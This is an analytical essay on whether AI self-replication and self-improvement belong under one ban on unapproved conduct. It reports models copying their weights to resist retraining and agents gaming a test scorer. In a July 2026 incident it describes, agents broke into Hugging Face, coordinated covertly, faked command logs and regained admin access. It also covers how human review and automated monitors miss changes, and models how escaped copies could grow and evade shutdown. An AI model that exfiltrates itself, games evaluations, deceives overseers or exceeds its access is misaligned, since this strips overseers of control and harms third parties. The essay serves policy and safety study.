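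Other reports concern models that copied their weights but did not necessarily start the copies. Copied weights are not a second running system until they are started. According to Tomorrow's World Today's *AI Models are Showing Signs of Defying Shutdown Commands*, Claude Opus 4 copied its weights to outside servers without authorisation when retraining against its values seemed imminent. Anthropic, its developer, wrote that such behaviours "show up only in exceptional circumstances". Palisade cites a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus did something similar in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. The attempts in both reports lacked approval, and the control makes the 2024 study more informative than a single run.

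*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* acknowledges that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations. Over the same period, from 2023 to 2025, AISI's measure of the ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent. If models became willing to replicate simply because they were able to, some spontaneous attempts should have appeared by 2025.

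### How easy the tests were

Another objection is that the researchers made copying too easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". The researchers had planted the weaknesses, and nobody was defending the machines. He also thinks a company with even moderate monitoring would notice an intruder sending 100 gigabytes of weights across its network each time it reached a new machine.

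Palisade concedes much of this. Its paper lists the missing defences and notes that the agents knew which machine to attack. Outside a laboratory, agents would have to find poorly protected machines with hardware powerful enough to run the model. Palisade expects this to be the main obstacle and did not test it. Its public simulator produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours but assumes an endless supply of targets, and the researchers call the result an upper limit in The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. They disagree with O'Reilly about monitoring, because companies that work with AI routinely move large models between machines, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

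A similar complaint about the Fudan studies is that the researchers supplied the computers and the credentials. Pan and colleagues answer that obtaining resources and copying are separate abilities, and that people already give agents access to other machines for convenience. The first point is fair if the claim is only about copying, but it also means their results can't show that a system would obtain a machine by itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues included that ability in RepliBench, whose 86 tasks also cover obtaining a model's weights, installing copies and keeping them running. They concluded that the five leading models they tested in 2025 posed no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many components. AISI, where they did this work, does not claim that a model that passed every component could perform the whole sequence.

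*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test under more realistic conditions. The researchers released a self-spreading agent on a test network of Linux, Windows and household devices with weaknesses common in real corporate networks. The agent spread, running its model on machines it had taken over. This weakens the objection that planted weaknesses fully explain such results. But the researchers had built the agent to spread, so the result adds no evidence about replication without human approval.

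In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models at Anthropic on cheap devices such as television boxes. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the separate steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models, starting with GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps, as The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the model in control ran elsewhere. If so, the tests share a limitation with Palisade's Claude and GPT runs, in which the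 model doing the work copied a different model instead of itself.

### Has any system crossed the red line?

If the Beijing clause bans the ability to self-copy, the Fudan claim was correct when the researchers made it. It would have been correct from July 2024, when Meta released the model, although nobody outside Meta had yet shown that the model could copy itself. By the time of the claim, thousands of people may have had the weights, and a ban could not have recovered them. The objection that the test conditions were easy has little force under this reading, because the model still copied itself even if a person supplied the machine.

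The word "assistance" in the clause is somewhat ambiguous. The researchers wrote the agent program and provided the hardware, and in the second study they also provided the credentials. Pan and colleagues count only help during the attempt as assistance. If preparation also counts, their systems had plenty of assistance, and Palisade's had less because those systems obtained their own access.

The clause could instead require barriers that stop a system from copying itself without approval. The Fudan trials don't show whether such barriers would work, because the systems tested had none to overcome. Palisade's agents overcame only very weak barriers, so their success is little evidence of whether the security at a large AI company would hold.

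None of the 14 successful copies in the first Fudan study would have violated a ban on unapproved conduct, because the people in charge of the machine had asked for every one. The same is true of the successes in Palisade's table. The best evidence of a violation came from a different laboratory, nine months after the Fudan announcement. Zhang and colleagues forbade Qwen3-32B to use the resources that a copy needs, and it made copies in nine trials out of ten. This is a violation only if a contradictory instruction counts as a refusal of permission.

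## AI research inside companies, where humans approve the improvement

Most of the work AI systems do today to improve their successors happens inside the companies that develop them, and people there approve it. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI use agents to write code, run experiments and find faults for the next model, and other people decide what to train and what to release. If this work could lead to catastrophe even with full human approval, a criterion based on lack of approval would not cover it.

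### What AI systems contribute to their successors

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a coding agent in February 2025. A typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is a count of lines that ignores quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

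Claude also runs experiments. With each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the program was at the start, so the April result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

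A more open-ended project studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much each team could close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

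Claude is weaker at judging what to try next. Anthropic had its models suggest alternatives for 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. For 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

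Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a broader measure that Anthropic published in September. The company rated its research work on a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). In August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, and Anthropic found no area in which it worked entirely alone.

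OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the staff's working time. The company believes it now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still need a lot of steering. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

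The companies reported all these figures themselves and chose what to measure. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody reports systematically on how much AI research is automated or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to better models. They find it unclear how much AI is speeding up the work, and they find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

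It is harder to establish whether progress has accelerated than how much code Claude writes. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's September safety report on the model, found no sustained twofold acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5 times the earlier pace. In November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a higher estimate after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its data included models that Anthropic has not released, which raised the estimate.

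This doesn't settle the matter. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Staff who used the best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Even if they were right, the models were improving only about twice as fast, so a large gain in individual output can accompany a much smaller gain in the pace of progress.

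### Four decisions that people make

People approve something different at each of several points in this work. The table combines Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their own work.

| Decision | What AI systems do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept a code change | Write most of the code and check it for faults | Direct the work and review the result |
| Whether to start or continue a training run | Write code for the run, monitor it and troubleshoot | Decide whether to scale up or pause |
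| What to research | Very little high-level planning | Set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue |
| Whether to release a model | No reported part in the decision | Decide whether to deploy it |

Approving one decision doesn't mean approving the others. An engineer who accepts a change that makes training 5 per cent faster is judging whether the code works. Nobody has asked her whether the company should train a more capable model, and the manager who approves the training run has probably not read her code. The company decides later whether to release the model, and by then it may have been using the model internally for months, including for research on the next one.

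A refusal may also have less effect than it seems to, because people may approve other training in its place. In August, after early evidence that OpenAI's model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company restricted the environments in which researchers could run it. Over the following week, the computing power going to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2 per cent. Increases for other models made up about 85 per cent of that fall, so the total in the training work that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers finding other uses for the hardware.

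The table doesn't include the pace of progress. That pace results from thousands of decisions about code, training runs and priorities, and people could approve every one of them without anyone agreeing that models should improve twice as fast as they did a year ago. Companies can also decide on the pace directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in September when he urged the industry to slow down, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But the approval criterion doesn't require companies to do so, because it applies to acts rather than to rates of progress.

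### Why the criterion misses this risk

The companies consider this work risky. Anthropic warns that today's models, on rare occasions, behave in ways that conflict with what their developers intended, and that this misalignment could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend it published its figures.

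Suppose a model has a slight tendency to hide its mistakes, and it writes some of the training data for its successor. One person approves the data after reading a sample. Another approves the training run, and a director approves the release after the new model passes its tests. The successor hides its mistakes slightly more often and more skillfully. Everyone who approved a step had the authority to refuse, so this case raises no concern under the approval criterion. Yet if this happened over several generations, it would be the process that Anthropic fears.

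Security is a more immediate problem. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems doing research inside a company have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence future systems. The company would have approved the agent and its access, and might well approve the altered code too.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Neither judgement depended on whether humans approved the improvements.

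A defender of the criterion could say that none of this is self-improvement, because people are improving a product and AI is one of their tools. That is correct on Lermen's narrow definition, which requires a system to rewrite the algorithm it is running on. But it does little to defend the criterion, because the Beijing clause also covers AI systems that build other AI systems. And if approved research is not self-improvement, a prohibition on unapproved self-improvement would not cover it, both because it is approved and because it is not self-improvement.

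A better defence is that the criterion only has to explain why copying and improving belong together. It doesn't have to imply that approved improvement is safe, just as a law against driving without a licence doesn't imply that licensed drivers never crash. This seems right but incomplete. A licence is worth having because drivers must pass a test to get it. Similarly, human approval is worth having if the approver learns something relevant about the change and can still stop it, which becomes difficult when there are too many changes to check.

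### How many reviewers would 30,000 agents need?

In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Assume that each agent proposes one change a day, and that a person needs ten minutes to check a change. Neither assumption comes from Anthropic. The daily review load would then be

$$30{,}000 \times 10 \text{ minutes} = 5{,}000 \text{ hours} = 625 \times 8 \text{ hours}$$

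If AI agents produced 30,000 changes a day, reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 625 full-time reviewers. If the agents' output doubled and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each change would get five minutes. After five doublings, it would get about 19 seconds. If the reviewers still spent ten minutes on each change, 30,000 unchecked changes would join the queue every day after the first doubling. To prevent this, the company would have to hire another 625 reviewers, then 1,250 more after the next doubling.

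The starting figure could be far too high or too low. Several agents may work on one change, and many changes are trivial, but a subtle change to a training method could take days to check. Whatever the starting figure, the time available to check each change halves if output doubles and the number of staff stays the same.

In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service, with an engineer overseeing it. Checking 800 fixes at ten minutes each takes about 133 hours, or nearly 17 working days. An engineer could do that in a month, though with little time for anything else. The engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to write the fixes, so even a month of checking would still save years of work. Such a large saving gives a company a strong reason to accept more changes than its staff can check carefully.

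Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can enter the codebase. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service, all of which engineers had missed. This improves on human review alone, but most of the bugs would still have got through. If an engineer accepts a change mainly because the automated reviewer found nothing wrong, a Claude model has in practice approved code that a Claude model wrote.

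Anthropic also relies on AI to select which of the agents' behaviour people see. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

Human approval can be meaningful even when people read little of what they approve. A tax office examines a small share of returns, and the system works tolerably well because taxpayers neither choose which returns it examines nor know in advance. But automated systems pick the 50 transcripts, so reading them can't reveal what those systems overlooked. A random sample would help, and so would the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, because an outsider chooses which research the staff must explain. Either measure would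 give a company a better claim to know what it was approving, even though most changes would still go unread.

### The reply that only meaningful approval counts

One could reply that a signature after 19 seconds shouldn't count as approval, because approval should come from someone who understands the change and could realistically refuse it. Under this standard, a company with overwhelmed reviewers would violate the rule even if its paperwork was complete.

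An article in the National Law Review describes how a company could require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor, and name a senior person to answer for the system. That person would need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding to know when to do so. The idea of a named supervisor comes from financial regulation, which requires brokers to name the people who supervise their automated trading systems. The supervisor of a trading program can stop it when it loses too much money, but the supervisor of a research programme may not have such a clear signal to watch for.

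*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, written after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, starts from the same lack of criteria for meaningful approval. It describes two thresholds and recommends two safeguards to have in place before each, but it does not supply the missing criteria.

A company reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering. The test is whether giving up the agents for software research would cost more productivity than laying off half of the company's engineers and researchers. If half the staff would produce half the output, this has a simple consequence. Let $m$ be the factor by which agents multiply output. Giving them up loses a share $1 - 1/m$ of current output, and

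$$1 - \frac{1}{m} > \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad m > 2$$

Anthropic's staff estimated the factor at about four in March, which at face value means the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic notes that such estimates can be too high, but this one would have to be at least twice the true figure to change the conclusion.

Before this point, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and ensure they are safe. They should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust the AI. They should also have tools that detect agents seriously misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

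The second threshold is more speculative, and the paper says that systems might never reach it. Agents would have to be able to improve themselves or other systems rapidly, for example within a year, to the point where the improved systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would also have to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and very little skilled human help.

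Before that happens, developers should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. Their security should also be strong enough to stop well-funded attackers, disloyal staff and the AI systems themselves from taking critical software.

Only the safeguard against misuse of computing power depends mainly on whether somebody gave permission. Developers would have to understand their training methods however many people had approved them, and would have to report a dangerous new capability even if the directors had agreed to every step that led to it. Strong security is partly about permission, since neither a thief nor an escaping model has any, but the need to secure a company's weights is clear without a theory of approval. The paper describes its thresholds as nonbinding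 communication tools, so treating them as a finished rule would be unfair. They still suggest that taking the Beijing clause seriously soon leads people to write about oversight.

### Does this save the criterion?

At a hypothetical company A, a person signs off every change after looking at it for 19 seconds. At company B, agents make most changes under a written rule, without individual sign-off. B's staff can explain the training method in detail, independent reviewers check a random sample of the work, and any large training run stops at fixed points until people have examined the results. B seems clearly safer than A because its staff understand the work and can stop it. A defender of the approval criterion can agree that B is safer, on the grounds that B has meaningful standing approval and A has only signatures, but calling the staff's understanding and control "meaningful approval"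 adds nothing to the explanation.

Permission still has some role, because oversight is of limited use if the people doing it can't refuse anything. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. If the evaluators discover that a training run is dangerous, the company will still decide whether to stop it, unless they also have the authority to do so. A standard of oversight therefore needs an approval rule that sets out who can refuse and at what point.

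The reply weakens the original argument for grouping self-improvement with self-replication. An engineer can easily give meaningful approval to twenty copies of a tested model, but a manager can give it to a more capable successor only after a great deal of work, and perhaps not even then. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If meaningful approval is routine for copying but sometimes unattainable for improvement, the standard gives regulators more reason to treat the two capabilities separately than to group them.

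Even meaningful approval would also permit some dangerous cases. A director might understand the risk of a training run, be free to refuse it, and approve it anyway because a competitor would otherwise take the lead. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of pressure. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but worries that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Most of the people exposed to the risk would have had no say in the director's decision.

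OpenAI gives the public some role when it writes that the decision to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". The public would need much better information first. KSL reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in METR's own report in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the acceleration would help others go faster.

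Public consent is a far more demanding condition than the "human approval" in the Beijing clause. It may be reasonable to require it for building systems that could escape human control, but hardly anyone would think a company needs it before starting another copy of its customer-service model.

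## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: other things agents did without approval

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without permission from anyone at either company. If lack of human approval is the reason to group self-replication with self-improvement, breaking into another company seems to belong there too. The incident is a good test of this objection to the grouping because the agents did many different unapproved things within a few days, and OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed accounts.

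### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a known flaw in a piece of software to break into it. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

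Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat. They could reach only a few services, including an internal store of software packages, which they began using as a message board on 8 July. They also found a way onto the internet, where one agent discovered working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. A day later, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. By the time Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, they had run code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

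Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact non-public information from their text. They had about 1,300 transcripts to read, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

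They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. It didn't, so they could have passed by submitting the answer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI says the agents' motive was to find the solutions online. The two accounts overlap, because 89 of the 100 were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. In both accounts, the agents wanted access mainly to get a better score.

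### How clearly approval was missing

OpenAI had approved some hacking, since it had told the agents to break into a target program using one specified flaw. Those instructions did not cover Hugging Face, and agents often acknowledged this in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The lack of approval was therefore clearer than in the upgrade test by Pan and colleagues, where an order to keep operating might have implied permission to copy. Hugging Face had not consented either, and OpenAI would have needed that consent even if it had ordered the attack.

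Some OpenAI staff had seen part of this behaviour in June. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were using the package store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Letting a run continue doesn't permit everything the agents do in it, and it isn't explicit approval. Because people can know about an unapproved act and let it continue, a record of what staff knew would not show what they had approved.

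The agents also sought approval from one another by posting proposals on the board and sometimes waiting for vetoes. One agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it as social engineering. Later, an AI agent helping the investigators played down a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository partly because its author had "approval from the board", meaning from other agents. The word "human" in the Beijing clause rules out this kind of approval. Few of the agents considered asking for human approval. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that thought about alerting a person, and none that did.

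### Whether any agent copied or changed itself

Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators report an agent that copied itself or changed its own weights. This is only weak evidence that none did. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches of the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving people and deleting messages, but none for self-replication or changes to weights. Their investigation also covered events only up to 13 July. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's account covers that episode and mentions no copying.

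In one event that looks a little like self-replication, the agent that had started the main message board sent its notes to a second agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. OpenAI had launched the second agent and it was already running, so the first agent had copied its notes but not itself. The second agent treated the first as its predecessor, took over its projects and organised the work of hundreds of other agents.

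Agents also wrote a small program and installed it on Hugging Face's machines, where it collected instructions and sent back results. This gave them control of more machines without copying the model onto any of them. If OpenAI had switched off its agents, the program would have kept checking for instructions without receiving any, whereas a copy of the model could have continued the work.

Some agents came closest to self-modification when they changed the software that carried out their commands. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had faked the recorded results of commands, and some agents could make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* counts the software connecting a model to its tools as part of a full copy. If that software is part of the system, these agents modified themselves. The change gave them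 a way to mislead a grader but not the ability to solve their tasks, so it fits Yampolskiy's category of self-modification without improvement better than it fits self-improvement.

Training is a less obvious case. While OpenAI was training the research model, agents sometimes completed tasks by tampering with infrastructure outside their task, and the training process rewarded them for it. This behaviour became more common during one training run, so the agents' unapproved acts had changed later versions of the model. OpenAI had approved the training without knowing how it would change the model, and there is no sign that any agent was trying to influence the training.

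### The objection that the criterion covers too much

OpenAI's summary of the unauthorised behaviour lists communicating through unauthorised channels, exploiting flaws in shared infrastructure, gaining internet access and entering other organisations' systems. It does not list self-replication or self-improvement. One of the investigators still called the incident "a major warning shot" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

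If self-replication and self-improvement belong together because an AI system can do either without approval, then break-ins, unsanctioned coordination and acquiring resources belong in the same group, which would soon become very large. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had recorded 44 cases of agents faking results, escaping from test environments or going against what their users wanted. A rule against all of these would require AI systems to do only what people allow. That may be a good rule, but it doesn't justify a separate red line on self-replication and self-improvement.

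The Beijing statement divides these acts among separate red lines. Those on power-seeking and cyberattacks probably cover most of what the agents did to Hugging Face. The power-seeking line prohibits undue increases in influence and doesn't mention approval. Lack of approval therefore can't explain why the scientists divided their list as they did.

But this objection can be pushed too far, because a reason for grouping two things can also apply to things outside the group. Parents may keep bleach and weedkiller in a locked cupboard because both are poisonous, even though there are other poisons in the house. But if the antifreeze is on an open shelf, "both are poisonous" doesn't fully explain what is in the cupboard. Similarly, a defender of the approval criterion needs to explain why break-ins are left out.

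### Only changes to a system's own footprint or power

A defender of this grouping can answer that it covers only unapproved changes to a system's own footprint or power. This narrower version excludes some of what the agents did. For example, an agent that describes a malicious change as harmless deceives someone, but the lie itself doesn't give the agent more machines or greater ability.

Stolen access is harder to exclude. The pair $(n, a)$, for the number of running copies and the ability of each, needs a third term $r$ for access and resources:

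$$\text{stealing access: } (n, a, r) \to (n, a, r'), \quad r' > r$$

The table applies this to five things that agents did in July.

| Act | Running copies | Ability of each model | Access and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using stolen Hugging Face credentials | Same | Same | More |
| Running their own code on outside machines | Same | Same | More |
| Building and sharing new tools | Same | Same | More, if tools count as resources |
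| Coordinating on the message board | Same | Same | More, if other agents' help counts |
| Crashing their own runs in risky experiments | Fewer | Same | Less |

A system's footprint includes its access and resources, so using stolen credentials enlarges it. The defender can't remove access from this definition without undermining the approval argument, whose first premise is that people accept a system on evidence about its ability and footprint. OpenAI accepted the risk of running these models with fewer safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. Once the agents had reached the internet, OpenAI was no longer running the test it had agreed to, even though the number of copies and the models' ability had not changed.

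A new tool can let an agent do more even though the model is no better. Coding agents write small tools for themselves all day, usually under a general instruction to get a job done, so if every tool counts as a gain in power, the rule covers ordinary programming. A defender of the rule could count only tools that get an agent past a restriction, such as the ones the agents used to reach the internet. That would be sensible, but the rule would then cover tools because they get past restrictions, regardless of how much power the agent gains.

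**Coordination.** OpenAI had launched every agent on the board, and their messages did not change the model. But Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. For example, an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not see what the scorer did next. Some agents therefore left behind programs to report the scorer's activity to the others. Coordination seems to count whether the "system" is a single agent, which gained the help of hundreds more, or all 1,200 together, which became more powerful without gaining a member.

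The agents' communication with each other was less clearly unapproved than the break-in. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and in May it had given agents the shared credentials they used to build the first message boards. But it had not approved agents on separate tests using the package store to help each other cheat. An inspector would need to know which agents could talk to each other, through which channel and about what.

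The last row of the table shows that the narrower version of the rule needs a small correction. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One was reluctant to give up its large remaining budget until other agents persuaded it. When such an experiment ended a run, it reduced the footprint without approval, so the rule should cover only increases.

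### Is the narrower version principled?

With that correction, the narrower version is principled, because it follows from the argument about what people accepted and gives a reason to leave out lies and faked results. But it still covers stolen access, some tools and probably coordination, and it combines the Beijing clause on copying and improving with the separate line on power-seeking. Under this version, copying and improving belong together as two of many ways for an AI system to gain power without permission.

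A defender of the grouping can limit it to self-replication and self-improvement by defining footprint as the number of copies and power as the model's ability. An "unapproved change to footprint or power" then just means unapproved copying or improving. These definitions are chosen to get the desired result, unless there is a separate reason to include only those two.

The difficulty of shutting down a copy is a good reason to worry more about copying than about stolen access, but it doesn't justify grouping copying with self-improvement. OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours after an alert on 19 July. It could stop these agents because they ran on its own machines, even when they were controlling someone else's, whereas a copy running elsewhere could have continued. Like Russell's objection to copying, this concern doesn't apply to a model that improves itself on its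 developer's server.

A more promising reason is that both could make a company's records of its AI systems wrong. If a company lists every AI system it is running, with test results for each, an unapproved copy would be missing from the list, and an unapproved improvement would make the test results out of date. Stealing credentials wouldn't affect the accuracy of the list or the results. This reason isn't tailored to copying and improving, because it also applies to an agent that secretly installs a different model, which would be missing from the list too. Palisade's Claude and GPT agents installed a different model with permission.

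The defender would still have to justify leaving access off the list. Recording access separately may be more practical, since permissions change more often than models do, but access is no less important to safety. Nothing reported so far rules out that OpenAI had a complete list of its running agents throughout the attack, including the about 700 that were breaking into Hugging Face.

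## An escaped model: two routes to catastrophe compared

OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face because they were still running on OpenAI's machines. Suppose a model instead copies its weights to a rented server that its developer doesn't know about, and the developer switches off the original. The copy can run for as long as it pays for the server. It could use its time and money to make more copies of itself or to make itself more capable, and no human has approved either.

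### More copies

In 2024, METR called the copying route "rogue replication". According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Such an agent has to pay for machines or steal them.

If it pays, a simple model of population growth applies. Each copy earns money, perhaps from freelance programming or fraud, and spends part of it on rent. The rest goes towards starting more copies. Meanwhile, people find some of the copies and shut them down. Let $i$ be what a copy earns in a day, $c$ what it costs to run, $s$ the cost of starting a new copy, and $d$ the share of copies that people shut down each day. The number of copies $N$ then changes as follows:

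$$g = \frac{i - c}{s} - d, \qquad N(t) = N(0)\,e^{gt}$$

The running cost in the table comes from Palisade's estimate that one A100 chip, enough for its smaller Qwen models, rents for \$1 to \$2 an hour. The other inputs are assumptions.

| | Growing population | Shrinking population |
|---|---|---|
| Income per copy per day (assumed) | \$50 | \$50 |
| Running cost per copy per day (at \$1.50 an hour) | \$36 | \$36 |
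| Cost of starting a copy (assumed) | \$200 | \$200 |
| Share of copies shut down each day (assumed) | 2% | 10% |
| Growth per day | +5% | −3% |
| Time to double or halve | Doubles in 14 days | Halves in 23 days |

In the growing case, one copy becomes about 8,000 in six months. In the shrinking case, 100 copies become about seven in three months. The copies earn money equally well in both cases, and only the rate of shutdowns differs.

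Income matters just as much, because growth stops when a copy earns only $c + ds$. That is \$40 a day in the growing case, so a one-fifth fall in income would stop growth. Thousands of copies looking for the same freelance jobs or the same victims would probably cause such a fall, and the population would then level off well before the formula suggests.

A larger model would have to earn more. Palisade's largest Qwen model needs two H100 chips, at \$5 to \$8 an hour, so each copy would have to make at least \$120 a day to cover its rent. The most capable models may also need specialised hardware. Palisade points out that an escaped model might avoid these constraints by training a smaller model to imitate it or by switching to a different model, but the system that spread would then differ somewhat from the one that escaped.

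A model that steals computing power doesn't have to rent it, so its growth depends on how many suitable, poorly protected servers it can find. The servers' owners may also notice that their own work is running slowly and look for the cause.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists large file transfers, unusual chip use, new model-serving software and network scanning as signs of copying, although ordinary AI companies produce most of these signs too. In Palisade's tests, the copies differed in how they arrived and how they were set up, so a description of one copy wouldn't reliably identify the next. But all copies of a model have the same weights and probably behave the same way, so a bank that learned to recognise one copy's fraud might recognise many others.

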